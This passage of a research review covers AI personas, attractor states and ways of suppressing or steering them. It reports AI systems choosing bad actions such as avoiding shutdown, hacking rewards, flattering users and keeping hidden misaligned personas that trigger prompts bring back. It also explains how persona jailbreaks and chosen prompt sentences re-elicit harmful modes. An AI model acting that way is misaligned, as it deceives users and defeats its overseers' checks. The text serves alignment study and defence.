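Pairing different models shows how firmly each holds to its tendencies, because its partner keeps pushing it away from where it would end up with a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping ran 17 such pairings. On average, the two models' final replies were 24% closer together than the final replies from their separate debates with copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano moved 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash did not move closer.

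Some of this closeness may reflect shared content, because the two final replies in a mixed debate respond to the same points in one conversation, while the self-play replies come from two separate conversations.

To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from A's self-play endpoint, s(A), to B's, s(B), for the same topic. If m is the point where A ended when it debated B, the pull on A is:

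α = (m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

When α is 0, A has not moved along the line, and when α is 1, it has reached B's position. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Haiku pulled all five of its partners more than they pulled it, although the difference with Qwen was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini from the same company, so its high value is weak evidence of how it would respond to other models.

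These values probably overstate the partner's influence, because two runs of the same model on the same topic rarely end in exactly the same place. If the self-play run happened to end far from the model's usual endpoint, the next run would tend to end nearer to it, which on average counts as movement towards the partner. Suppose, for example, that a typical run ends as far from its model's usual endpoint as the two models' usual endpoints are from each other. Then α would average about one third even if the partner had no influence. Ko and Geiping report a baseline of this kind for movement to the side of the line (0.75, compared with 0.82 observed) but not for movement along it.

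The differences in α between models are harder to attribute to random variation. If random variation explained α, Haiku would probably have a higher value than Gemini Flash, because its endpoints varied much more from topic to topic. Instead, Haiku's α was half of Gemini Flash's 0.54.

The content of the replies is further evidence that the models really influence each other. Haiku comments on the conversation itself far more than the other models do, with lines such as "The conversation was real and constrained." In self-play, it scored 0.33 for such comments, while Qwen, the next highest, scored 0.12. Other models made these comments more often when they debated Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash-Lite made their partners more flattering.

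Haiku also tended to talk about the conversation itself in Anthropic's tests, which used open-ended prompts instead of debates. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that this was the most common topic between copies of Haiku 4.5, at about 50%. Two research groups found the same tendency from very different starting points, which is better evidence of an attractor than the basin score.

Models that adopted a partner's style did not always adopt its opinion. Ko and Geiping had the models rate their agreement with statements about the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers, and GPT models that had started as opponents sometimes became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive.

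An informal example shows how much a partner can influence a model. A reader of the LessWrong experiments had GPT-4o talk to one of the "spiral" personas mentioned earlier. GPT-4o had no persona description and could not see its partner's, but it replied in the same solemn, mystical style. When two ordinary copies of GPT-4o had talked to each other, they discussed stakeholder engagement.

### Whether the bliss state has gone

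The bliss state has faded from Anthropic's two-copy test. By the time of the Mythos Preview card, the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 was "performativity", roughly whether a statement is sincere or a performance. *Section 5*, a summary of that card's model welfare chapter, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour for Mythos Preview. Korpman (2026) reports in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* that Anthropic continued the test up to Claude Fable 5.1, the model covered in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026).

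Korpman argues that the test covers only one of the settings in which spiritual behaviour can appear. Opus 4.5 showed it in 5% of conversations between two copies but in 98% of monologues by a single copy. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed a similar increase. The behaviour became rare in monologues only with Opus 4.7 (12.5%) and Opus 4.8 (3.5%).

The monologues also help to choose between explanations of the bliss state. A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, considers whether it is a kind of breakdown. Identical copies might lose track of which is which and start writing about the dissolution of the self, or the models might run short of memory and use spiritual language because it needs less context. Confusion between two copies cannot be necessary if a single copy produces the behaviour 98% of the time. Alexander's explanation fits the monologues better, because a model that continues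 its own monologue also builds on its own output.

The reason the state faded is largely unknown. Anthropic measures spiritual behaviour in its audits and could have trained against it, but the measurements alone do not show that it did. The timing suggests more than one change. If Anthropic had removed Claude's underlying interest in the subject before Opus 4.5, the monologues should have changed along with the conversations. The first change may instead have affected how Claude responds to a partner. A model that asks whether an exchange is sincere, as Opus 4.6 often does, is less likely to answer gratitude with more gratitude. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.5 also spread out instead of converging in Ko and Geiping's debates, although these were short.

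Publicity is an unlikely cause. Articles about blissful Claudes would have given later models more examples to imitate, as the Sydney transcripts did.

The behaviour has not disappeared entirely. Korpman could still elicit it with other kinds of monologue, including one that offered the model a menu of topics. A menu that lists spirituality would partly suggest the answer, so such results show that Claude can still enter this mode, but not that it would drift into it unprompted.

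## Suppressing a mode through training

Anthropic has not said whether it trained Claude out of the bliss state. A developer can try to train a mode away by lowering its reward, changing the fine-tuning examples, or changing the pretraining data. All of these can make a mode much rarer, but a mode that no longer appears in ordinary tests can still return under the right prompt.

### What a reward does to an unwanted mode

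For a prompt x, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model looks for the new probabilities p′ that maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β × D(p′ ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward r of the responses y that the new model, p′, writes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, p. It is the average of ln(p′(y | x) / p(y | x)) over the new model's responses, and is zero if the two models are the same. β sets how heavily D is penalized. Without this penalty, the model that maximizes the objective would write only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, even if that response scored highest because of a flaw in the reward.

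The solution is the formula given earlier for the goblin reward, here with the factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's responses are hostile, and that a hostile response receives a reward 5β lower than any other response. Training then multiplies the odds of hostility by e^−5, or about 1/148. The odds fall from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 14,700, and the probability falls from 1% to about 0.007%. A larger reward gap would lower the probability further, but no finite gap would reduce it to zero.

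A prompt can reverse the change. Evidence multiplies odds, and the natural logarithm of that factor gives the strength of the evidence in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To make hostility as likely as not, the prompt has to supply 9.6 nats, of which 4.6 offset the mode's original rarity and 5 offset the training. The cutting remark in an earlier example, which a hostile speaker was 30 times as likely to make, supplies 3.4 nats, so three independent remarks of that kind would be enough.

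This calculation assumes that the model has learned the full gap of 5β for every prompt. The gap may be smaller on kinds of prompt that training never covered, and if it is zero, 4.6 nats are enough. Training also has fewer chances to penalise the mode as the mode becomes rarer, because the model learns from responses that it samples, and a mode that appears once in 14,700 responses is rarely among them.

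The same arithmetic applies to anything else that earns a higher reward. If two phrasings are equally likely and one scores β higher, its share rises from 50% to 73%, or to 95% if the gap is 3β. Slight preferences among raters can therefore make a model's writing flatter and more uniform, even if nobody objected to the phrasings that disappear. The refusals of harmless role play mentioned earlier can arise in a similar way.

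### How a prompt can bring a rare mode back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Any model can be split into two parts like this, so the theorem depends on two further assumptions. On a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1, the ill-behaved component must average no higher than some negative value γ, whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable, which means that each further sentence it writes supplies, on average, more than d nats of evidence that it is the author. (Wolf and colleagues call this quantity β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty above.)

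Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average behaviour below γ + ε. The number of sentences that guarantees this is:

n = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/d sentences. If the hostile mode in the example has d = 5 and we choose ε = 0.1, three sentences are enough.

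For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. On those estimates, the starting weight α is at most about one in 66 million. To test the theory, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat model. They calculated that the turning point would come after about three sentences, and the chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a similar number. A system prompt that asked for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. Generating k responses and keeping the best also helps little, because it adds only ln k to the numerator.

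Wolf, Wies and colleagues also found that d was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base model. They conjecture that reward training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has a larger effect. In the first version of the paper (2023), they derived that once a prompt has misaligned a model, realigning it takes about as much text as the prompt contained, a result that bears more directly on attractor states.

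Real chatbots depart from the assumptions in several ways. Nobody can extract the two components from a model, so the experiments used fine-tuned stand-ins. A bad persona may also stop being bad after some prompts, as when ChatGPT dropped out of the DAN role. Finally, in the mixture, all text counts as evidence in the same way, whoever wrote it, but a chatbot can learn that an insult in the user's message is weak evidence about how the Assistant will reply.

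The theorem covers prompts chosen to elicit a behaviour. It shows that lowering a mode's probability does not protect against a determined user. It does not estimate how often an ordinary conversation would supply the same evidence by accident, which determines whether a mode like Sydney affects users who never tried to elicit it.

### Written principles and character

A penalty makes one kind of response less likely without specifying what should replace it. Character training instead starts from a description of the persona the developer wants. Anthropic calls its description Claude's constitution. Marks and colleagues see it as an attempt to create a new AI archetype, which post-training then draws out of the model.

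According to the persona selection model, a language model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on the AIs in its training text, many of which are villains such as HAL 9000. Some of the traits Anthropic wants are also rare in fiction. Few characters are comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, so Marks and colleagues want to write such characters into the training data.

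Anthropic has compared this approach with training on the behaviour directly. It trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas that resembled its tests for agentic misalignment, which is harmful behaviour by a model carrying out a task on its own. This training improved the model's results on those tests but not on automated audits that differed from the training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour more generally, although these texts looked little like the tests. Together, high-quality documents and stories reduced agentic misalignment by more than a factor of three.

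The selection rule may explain the difference. Many characters would give the right answer to a staged dilemma, including one who behaves well only in dilemmas of that form. A story that explains why an AI acted as it did rules out more of these characters.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training, which companies had already been using for some time. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. Their method combines Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles, with synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. They report that this shapes the persona more effectively, and with more control, than a restrictive system prompt or steering. They measured the change by looking at the models'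 revealed preferences, meaning what a model chooses rather than how it describes itself.

If the Assistant is itself an attractor state, defining it more strongly should enlarge its basin and make other modes rarer, without a separate penalty for each. This method is limited because it strengthens whatever character the developer has written down, including any mistakes in the description, as the malevolent persona shows.

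### Inoculation prompting

Some training examples teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. To train on them, a developer can use inoculation prompting, which leaves the answers unchanged but adds an instruction to show the bad habit. The developer removes the instruction when the model is deployed.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits from this training. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

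The selection rule explains this the same way it explained the security course. An answer given on instruction is weak evidence about the character who gave it. Tan and colleagues attribute the same effect to the instruction making the answer less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure during training to change how the model behaves everywhere else.

Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that training on narrow data can cause. This held for three datasets: one of insecure code, one of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and one containing only eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

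The effect depends on what the instruction means. A prompt about writing code that did not mention errors did not work, although it closely resembled one that did. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The result was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

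Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found the same technique independently and tested it on smaller open models in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed others. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less afterwards. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The technique also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

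Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most reliably brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, instructions that did this better also tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction brought out any cheating, probably because the base model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

The technique requires the developer to know the bad habit in advance and be able to describe it. It is also sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to, and one model followed instructions less well after inoculated training on clean data. Preliminary runs also suggested that the protection weakens as training goes on.

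Both papers used fine-tuning on fixed examples. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has also applied inoculation to reinforcement learning in its own production setting, where MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. A related technique, preventative steering, supplies the bad trait through the model's activations instead of the prompt.

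### Texts about AI in the pretraining data

Inoculation and rewards both start from a model that has already learned associations about how AIs behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed those associations during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

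The team then asked each model questions that described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one. The bad action gave the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The team took 2,671 of the questions from articles on AI safety and wrote thousands of synthetic documents about each situation. They took another 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no documents about those.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad action chosen, article questions | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
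|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The result for the textbook questions is more impressive because the model had not read about those situations. On the article questions, filtering reduced the log-odds of a bad choice by about 0.6 nats, and adding good examples reduced them by about 2.1. These figures are rough because they come from percentages averaged over many questions.

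Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Filtered text contains almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. By this reasoning, a developer worried about Sydney might gain more from adding accounts of chatbots that stay calm under provocation than from deleting the Sydney transcripts. However, the experiment did not target any particular persona.

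The benefit lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harmful documents had a less consistent effect. After the same post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily once the model represents it well. When the team added harmful documents only late in training, the damage could last.

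Good documents can also be added late in base-model training. When 500 million tokens of them were added in the final 1%, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many tokens were added throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model.

The training also made the models slightly less capable. Their average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model trained on good documents throughout lost the most, dropping from 85% to 74% on a set of easy science questions. Each version took about 20,000 hours to train on a high-end chip, so the team trained each one only once and cannot tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

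The two-option questions are also much simpler than a long conversation, and a model that picks the good action from a list may not behave that way over fifty turns. Training on text about good AIs did not protect a model from emergent misalignment when it was later fine-tuned on narrow bad examples.

### Whether the mode is gone or hidden

The main objection to training against a mode is that the model may learn to suppress it only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that something like this happens. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under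 that prompt was still 22.3%.

The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model showed no sign of misalignment when it answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

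Later training on good examples worked better. OpenAI had repaired a misaligned model with about 120 examples, as measured by standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples and found that the coding prompt still produced misaligned answers, though only 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

Inoculated models are sensitive to a wider range of cues. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, became misaligned even under system prompts as harmless as "You are a direct, honest assistant". It was misaligned especially often under a prompt that closely matched two of the instructions xAI blamed for MechaHitler. The same prompt did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1, so how dangerous an instruction is depends on the model's earlier training.

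The most extreme result came from a dataset that makes GPT-4.1 adopt a Hitler persona when a question specifies a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests with that format. With inoculation and no system prompt, it almost never did. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate rose close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some of the models. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under wording very close to the original.

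The security-course control, described earlier as support for the selection rule, has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching purposes looked harmless on standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question had a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

These cues do not fit a simple Bayesian account. An instruction to be honest is not evidence that the speaker is malicious, and an instruction to avoid unexpected characters is evidence against such a character. The models seem to have learned to misbehave when a prompt resembles the training prompts, regardless of its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. The closer a prompt's activations are to those of the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behaviour it brings back, and activation similarity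 predicts this effect better than text similarity.

Moving inoculation to an earlier stage does not remove the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that, before post-training, learn an invented word as a label for bad behaviour. Every tested prompt containing the word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too.

There is also evidence that training does more than hide a mode. Dubiński and colleagues found that the methods they tested often lowered the rate of misalignment even when a cue was present, though the Hitler persona was an exception. Training on the model's own responses also helped. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Restoring that prompt later produced misalignment 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6%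 when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, two variants of the prompt had no effect. Training on written reasoning along with the answers also reduced the problem. Production training is probably closer to these milder cases than to fine-tuning on another model's answers.

None of these experiments shows a model concealing a persona on purpose, since a model trying to do so would be unlikely to reveal the persona when fishing is mentioned. Marks and colleagues still worry about deliberate concealment because of the selection rule. If a developer trains a chatbot to claim that it does not know its system prompt, the training favours a character who lies. Training it to say that it can't reveal the prompt keeps the prompt secret without favouring such a character. A model trained to deny having emotions might also learn to write a character who has them and hides them. Both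 are predictions of the theory rather than experimental results.

If a developer trains a model on examples resembling a test, the model can pass that test while the mode remains hidden, so the test is no longer reliable. Anthropic's staged dilemmas had this problem, and the company calls such training risky for that reason. A better check uses tests that the training examples don't resemble, along with prompts that copy the format, subject and wording of the suspect training data.

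Researchers are also trying to remove the cues themselves. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) has inoculated models answer questions without the inoculation prompt, then trains them to give the same answers with it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of consistency training on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it made sycophancy worse.

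## Measuring and steering the persona inside the network

Tests of a model's replies can miss a persona that appears only under certain prompts, so researchers have also looked for personas in the model's activations. There they can track a persona from one reply to the next and sometimes change it while the model runs.

### Turning a trait into a direction

The standard method compares two sets of replies. A researcher has the model answer the same questions with a trait and without it, averages the activations at one layer over each set, and subtracts:

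d = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

v = d / |d|

The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, such as the subject of the questions. The vector v is d scaled to length 1. For any later activations h, the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, called the projection, is a number that shows how far h lies in the direction of the trait.

A hypothetical network has only two activations per token, which average (4, 3) with the trait and (1, −1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages project to 4.8 and −0.2. A new reply with activations (2, 1) projects to 2, a little under halfway between them.

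Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this method in a paper summarised in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). A researcher names and defines a trait, and the software writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, collects the replies and computes the vector. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method doesn't need a large dictionary of features. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model flatter the user, and adding the evil vector made it talk about unethical acts.

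Developers can use these vectors to monitor a model. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. When the model's reply showed the trait, the projection onto that trait's vector was already high before the reply began. A developer could in principle intervene before the user sees such a reply.

Developers can also use these vectors to check training data. Chen and colleagues scored examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, by how much each was likely to strengthen a trait. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed it. Some high-scoring examples did not look like problems to a human reader. Requests for romantic or sexual role play activated the sycophancy vector, and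 answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

Such a check finds only traits that somebody has thought to define, so it would not have flagged OpenAI's goblins. The standard method also fails for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a direction the method could not extract from a model could still be recovered using a vector from a related fine-tuned version.

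### Adding the trait during training

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to limit a bad trait when a developer has to train a model on data that would teach it. They first trained as usual and then subtracted the persona vector whenever the model ran, which reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. They then tried preventative steering, which adds the vector during training and stops adding it afterwards.

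Adding a bad trait during training can protect a model from it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the training examples fit best when the projection on the sycophancy vector is 6, and the model starts at 0. Training would normally change the weights until they supply all 6. If the developer adds 4, the weights have to supply only 2, and the model is left at 2 when the developer stops adding the vector. If the developer subtracts 4 instead, the weights have to supply 10, and the finished model is more sycophantic than it would have been without the intervention.

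Nadaf cites some evidence for this second effect. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They used one model with 7 billion parameters and one run per condition. They offer the same explanation, that training compensates for the subtraction. Nadaf's own method removed the persona directions during training instead of pushing against them. It suppressed misalignment in ordinary tests, but an inoculation-style trigger prompt brought it back.

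According to Anthropic, preventative steering maintained good behaviour with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), reported less favourable results for the same two models and a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning on bad examples raised sycophancy and hallucination to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering tested, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination between 70% and 95%.

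The steering may have been too weak. Tang and colleagues tried strengths only up to 3, while *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried 1 and 5 and got its best results with 5.

The audit also found side effects on refusals. Adding the hallucination vector during training reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one safety test from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model. The steering may mainly have prevented damage from the training examples, which themselves weakened refusals. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In the larger Qwen model, it slightly improved results on one safety test, but on another it raised the share of unsafe prompts that the model answered from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that a vector named after one trait can also affect other traits, which a developer who checks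 only the named trait and general knowledge would miss.

### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot's persona consists of many traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that distinguish whole characters. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. For each role, they used five system prompts and the same 240 questions, which produced 1,200 answers. A judge model discarded answers that were not in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each character.

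They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 directions were enough to capture 70% of the variation among the characters.

The first direction was almost the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters near the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 set by the most extreme roles, the default Assistant lay within 0.03 of one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of the other leading directions. Characters inside these models therefore differ most in, roughly, how much they resemble the Assistant.

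When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the first direction again separated traits expected of the Assistant, such as calm and methodical, from traits like flippant and bitter. This suggests that the result doesn't depend solely on the list of roles, which they drew up with the help of a Claude model.

The experiments used a simpler direction, the Assistant Axis, which is the model's average activation as the default Assistant minus its average activation when fully playing a role. It points in much the same direction as the first principal component. A high projection on it means the model is close to its usual Assistant behaviour.

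To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models along it while the models played 50 roles similar to the Assistant, such as lawyer or researcher. Without steering, the models usually kept saying they were AI systems. When steered away from the Assistant, they became more likely to take the role literally. For example, when asked to be an economist, Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. When steered further, Llama and Gemma spoke in mystical and theatrical prose whatever the role, somewhat like two Claudes in the bliss state.

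### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. When they ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through the base version, the first principal component was nearly identical to the post-trained model's (a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction). This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it processes text about them, but not that it would write them the same way.

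In a second experiment, the researchers steered two base models along the axis towards the Assistant and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious purposes. The Assistant seems to have got much of its character from helpful humans in the pretraining text, and post-training then added its identity as an AI.

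Directions for single traits also appear early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits from 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chatbot. Adding the evil vector still worked after the model had been trained on preferences between answers, but it had less effect, so post-training had made the trait harder to bring out without removing its direction.

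### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues studied persona drift, a gradual movement away from the Assistant, by having a second model play the user. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns in this role so that the results would not depend on one simulated user's habits. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. The tested models had no system prompt.

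All three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding. They drifted far along the axis in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Writing generally caused little drift, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

The researchers found that the least Assistant-like replies came after messages in which the user revealed emotional vulnerability, demanded that the model describe its own experience, asked for writing in a specific voice, or accused the model of hiding behind its training. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to the Assistant.

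### Whether drift locks in

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message and not on where the model was before. They converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and used these to predict the model's next position. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. If the conversation had locked the model into a persona, its position should have depended heavily on where it was a turn earlier.

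This counts against strong lock-in, but less than the figures suggest. We can write the position after the nth message as a mixture:

p(n) = k × p(n−1) + (1 − k) × f(n)

Here f(n) is the position that the latest message would produce by itself, and k is the fraction of the previous position that carries over. If a conversation stays on one subject, f hardly changes, and p settles near f whether k is 0 or 0.8. In both cases, the latest message predicts the position well because it resembles the messages before it, and the position changes so little that much of the change may be noise. Carryover is clear only when the subject changes. The model then moves to its new position at once if k is 0, but covers only a fifth of the distance in the next reply if k is 0.8.

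In one of the study's conversations, the kind of request changed partway through. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people with insider trading, and Qwen's projection dropped as it gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection further, while ordinary requests for explanations raised it. After enough of these ordinary requests, the projection was back in the Assistant's usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful question, about a fake passport, in half of the runs.

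Lu and colleagues see an "Assistant attractor" in this conversation. The model returned to the Assistant persona even though the original instruction was still in the transcript. However, this took several suitable messages, so the user helped to bring it about. The gradual recovery also suggests that some of the earlier persona carries over from turn to turn.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

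To test whether models behave worse as they drift from the Assistant, the researchers had them answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then asked a harmful question in the next turn. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

Distance from the Assistant therefore explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon answers harmfully more often. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers, so a low projection works better as a warning that harm is possible than as a measure of harm.

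Jailbreaks that assign a persona had a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 combinations of persona prompt and harmful question from an existing collection. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a persona. Steering towards the Assistant substantially reduced the harmful answers. The steered models usually still discussed the subject but gave a harmless response. Asked as an "eco-extremist" how to disrupt businesses, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism.

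### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that need no correction, and can damage other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which steers only when the activation's projection onto the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds that both the intended effect of steering and the damage it causes can vary sharply with the layer and strength.

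The formula follows from looking for the smallest change to h that brings its projection up to τ. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already at least τ, no change is necessary. Otherwise the projection has to rise by τ − ⟨h, v⟩. The shortest way to achieve this is to move straight along v, since any sideways movement makes the change larger without raising the projection. Because v has length 1, moving a distance of τ − ⟨h, v⟩ along it raises the projection by exactly that amount. Both cases fit into one formula:

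h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose the threshold is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activations don't change. Ordinary steering with a strength of 3 would also raise 2 to 5, but it would raise 7 to 10. The name is a little confusing because the method sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" for a maximum.

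Lu and colleagues had to apply the floor at several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. They tried four thresholds and chose the one that best balanced safety and ability, which is close to the default Assistant's average projection. Anthropic describes the method as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged, but a floor near the average probably also alters many ordinary replies slightly.

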